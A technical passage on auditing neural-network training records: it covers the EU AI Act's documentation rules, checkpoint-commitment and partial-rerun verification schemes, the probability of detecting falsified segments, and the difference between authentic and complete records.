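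The leading closed developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish the parameters of their flagship models, so there are no public checkpoints to compare. Their system cards mainly cover capabilities and safety tests, and describe the training data only in general terms. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it would give no details of the dataset or training method. An outsider who wants to trace such a model's behaviour must use a stand-in, with the limits described earlier.

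The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to document the training process and share this documentation with the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices, the type and origin of the data, how the provider selected and cleaned the data, the computing power used and the training time. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence need only the summary and a copyright policy, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

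The list of required contents doesn't mention checkpoints, optimizer states, data order or restarts. A developer could meet the documentation duty by describing the training recipe accurately and still be unable to say which batch came before update 5,300. Authorities assessing compliance can ask for further information, but the developer can't provide states it didn't save.

### Checking a record by rerunning part of it

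The most thorough way to check a record that a developer hands over is to repeat the whole training run and compare the result with the released model. This takes as much computation as the original training, so researchers have looked for ways to check only part of the run.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) contains an early scheme for checking training records. The developer saves checkpoints, records which examples it used between them and provides hashes of the data. The checker picks some stretches of training and tests whether training on the recorded data leads from one checkpoint to the next. The developer has to reveal only the data for those stretches, which matters if the rest is secret.

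Jia and colleagues developed Proof-of-Learning in 2021 to prove who owned a model, since only the original developer would have the intermediate checkpoints (*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, 2023). In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud ask instead how a developer can prove that a given dataset produced a given model. The developer supplies a training transcript with the data, settings and checkpoints, and checking it must take much less compute than the original training.

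Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use partial reruns to check scientific results. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The developer divides the run into segments, here of 50 updates.
2. For each segment, the developer saves the full state at the start, the list of examples in each batch and the parameters at the end.
3. The developer combines the hashes of these files into one short code and publishes it. Changing any file later would change the code, so the developer has now committed to the record.
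4. The checker draws some segments at random, after the commitment.
5. The checker reruns each one and compares the result with the recorded end point.

The comparison allows for small hardware differences. If a segment starts at $w$ and the record says it ends at $w'$, and the rerun ends at $\hat w$, the error is

$$e=\frac{\lVert\hat w-w'\rVert}{\lVert\hat w-w\rVert}$$

The error is the distance between the recorded and rerun end points, divided by the distance the rerun covered. For example, if a model's only parameter starts at 0 and ends at 1.98 in the record but at 2 in the rerun, the error is 0.02/2, or 1%. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw when they reran segments of their own honest run.

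They tested the method on 1,620 runs of networks with up to 500,000 parameters, checking ten segments per run. Combined with statistical tests, it rejected every run in which they had altered the gradients or labels throughout. It also rejected 4.4% of the unaltered runs of one image classifier, but none of the unaltered runs of the other two kinds of network. Rerunning the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The entire check required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mainly because the checker trained a reference model first.

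Detection relied mostly on rerunning training. A check that needs less compute uses only statistics of the gradients, such as their size and spread, and no checkpoints. When Nguyen and colleagues compared a partly fabricated run with a genuine one, checks of this kind rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time.

*OVIG* (2026) describes a similar scheme for developers who train models on behalf of others. It uses one ordered chain of committed states, so the end of each interval is also the start of the next. A committee reruns the chosen intervals on its own hardware and compares the gradients at the two end points. Longer intervals require fewer saved states but more computing per check.

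False records have passed some published checks, so a pass is evidence and not proof.

### The chance of catching a few altered segments

Suppose a share $s$ of the segments is false, and every false segment fails when someone reruns it. The chance that $k$ random checks miss all the false segments is then at most $(1-s)^k$. If a tenth of the segments are false, the chance of missing them all is up to 35% with ten checks and less than 5% with 29.

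Attribution may depend on far less than a tenth of a run. If $m$ out of $N$ segments are false, the exact chance of catching at least one is

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The table applies this to a run of 100,000 updates, divided into 1,000 segments of 100 updates.

| False segments | 10 checks | 29 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.9% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 8.5% | 27% |
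| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | 95.5% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a single false segment in a run of 1,000, a checker has to test 950 of them. If three segments are false, about 630 checks are enough. Random checks are therefore a good way to show that most of a record is genuine, but they can't reliably rule out a change to one batch unless they cover almost the whole run.

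The checker can do better by choosing some segments deliberately. If an attribution traces a behaviour to a file that the record places at update 5,300, rerunning the segment containing that update directly tests whether the record is right about the file. This doesn't help if the record omits the file that was really responsible, because the attribution will then identify something else. So a checker should rerun both chosen and random segments.

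The tolerance also limits what a rerun can detect. A SciCheck segment uses 6,400 examples, 128 in each of 50 batches. One example would account for 0.016% of the parameters' movement if all the examples pushed equally in the same direction, or about 1.3% if their pushes were equally large but in random directions. For the image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84%, because its GPU calculations weren't exactly repeatable. A rerun with such a tolerance can't confirm that a batch contained one example and not another, which attribution often depends on. Runs that repeat bit for bit, such as those of Open-1B, don't need a tolerance, so changing even one example would normally show up in a rerun.

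### A true record can still be incomplete

A record is authentic if its entries match what happened, and complete if it contains everything that shaped the model. A rerun tests only authenticity. SwaFlow's states, for example, can be authentic even though the noise is missing.

A gap in the record is easiest to miss at the start. If the first checkpoint already contains the effects of earlier training, every later segment can pass a rerun even though the record omits the data that produced a behaviour. A developer can rule this out by generating the initial parameters from a published seed, which a checker can use to regenerate them. Each segment then has to begin where the previous one ended. The last state should match the released model exactly, or the record should list the states the developer averaged.

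The records an attribution needs depend on the claim. Showing that training used a file at update 5,300, and estimating the file's effect, requires authentic records from that update onwards. Ruling out every other file requires a complete record of the run. A developer who says that a behaviour did not come from a certain supplier's data also needs the complete record, because a few successful reruns can't support that claim.

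Attribution methods do not protect against false records. AA-Score, the stage-by-stage method of Zhang and colleagues, treats the recorded parameters and momentum as the observed values. If the record were false, the method would estimate the effects of a run that never took place, and the error would not be visible in the scores.

The timing of a commitment therefore matters. If a developer publishes hashes during training, nobody can rewrite the record undetected after a complaint. A typical hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes for 1,000 checkpoints take 32 kilobytes. They reveal nothing useful about the parameters, so closed developers could publish them without releasing a model or its data. But developers must also keep the checkpoints and the log, since hashes can't restore them.
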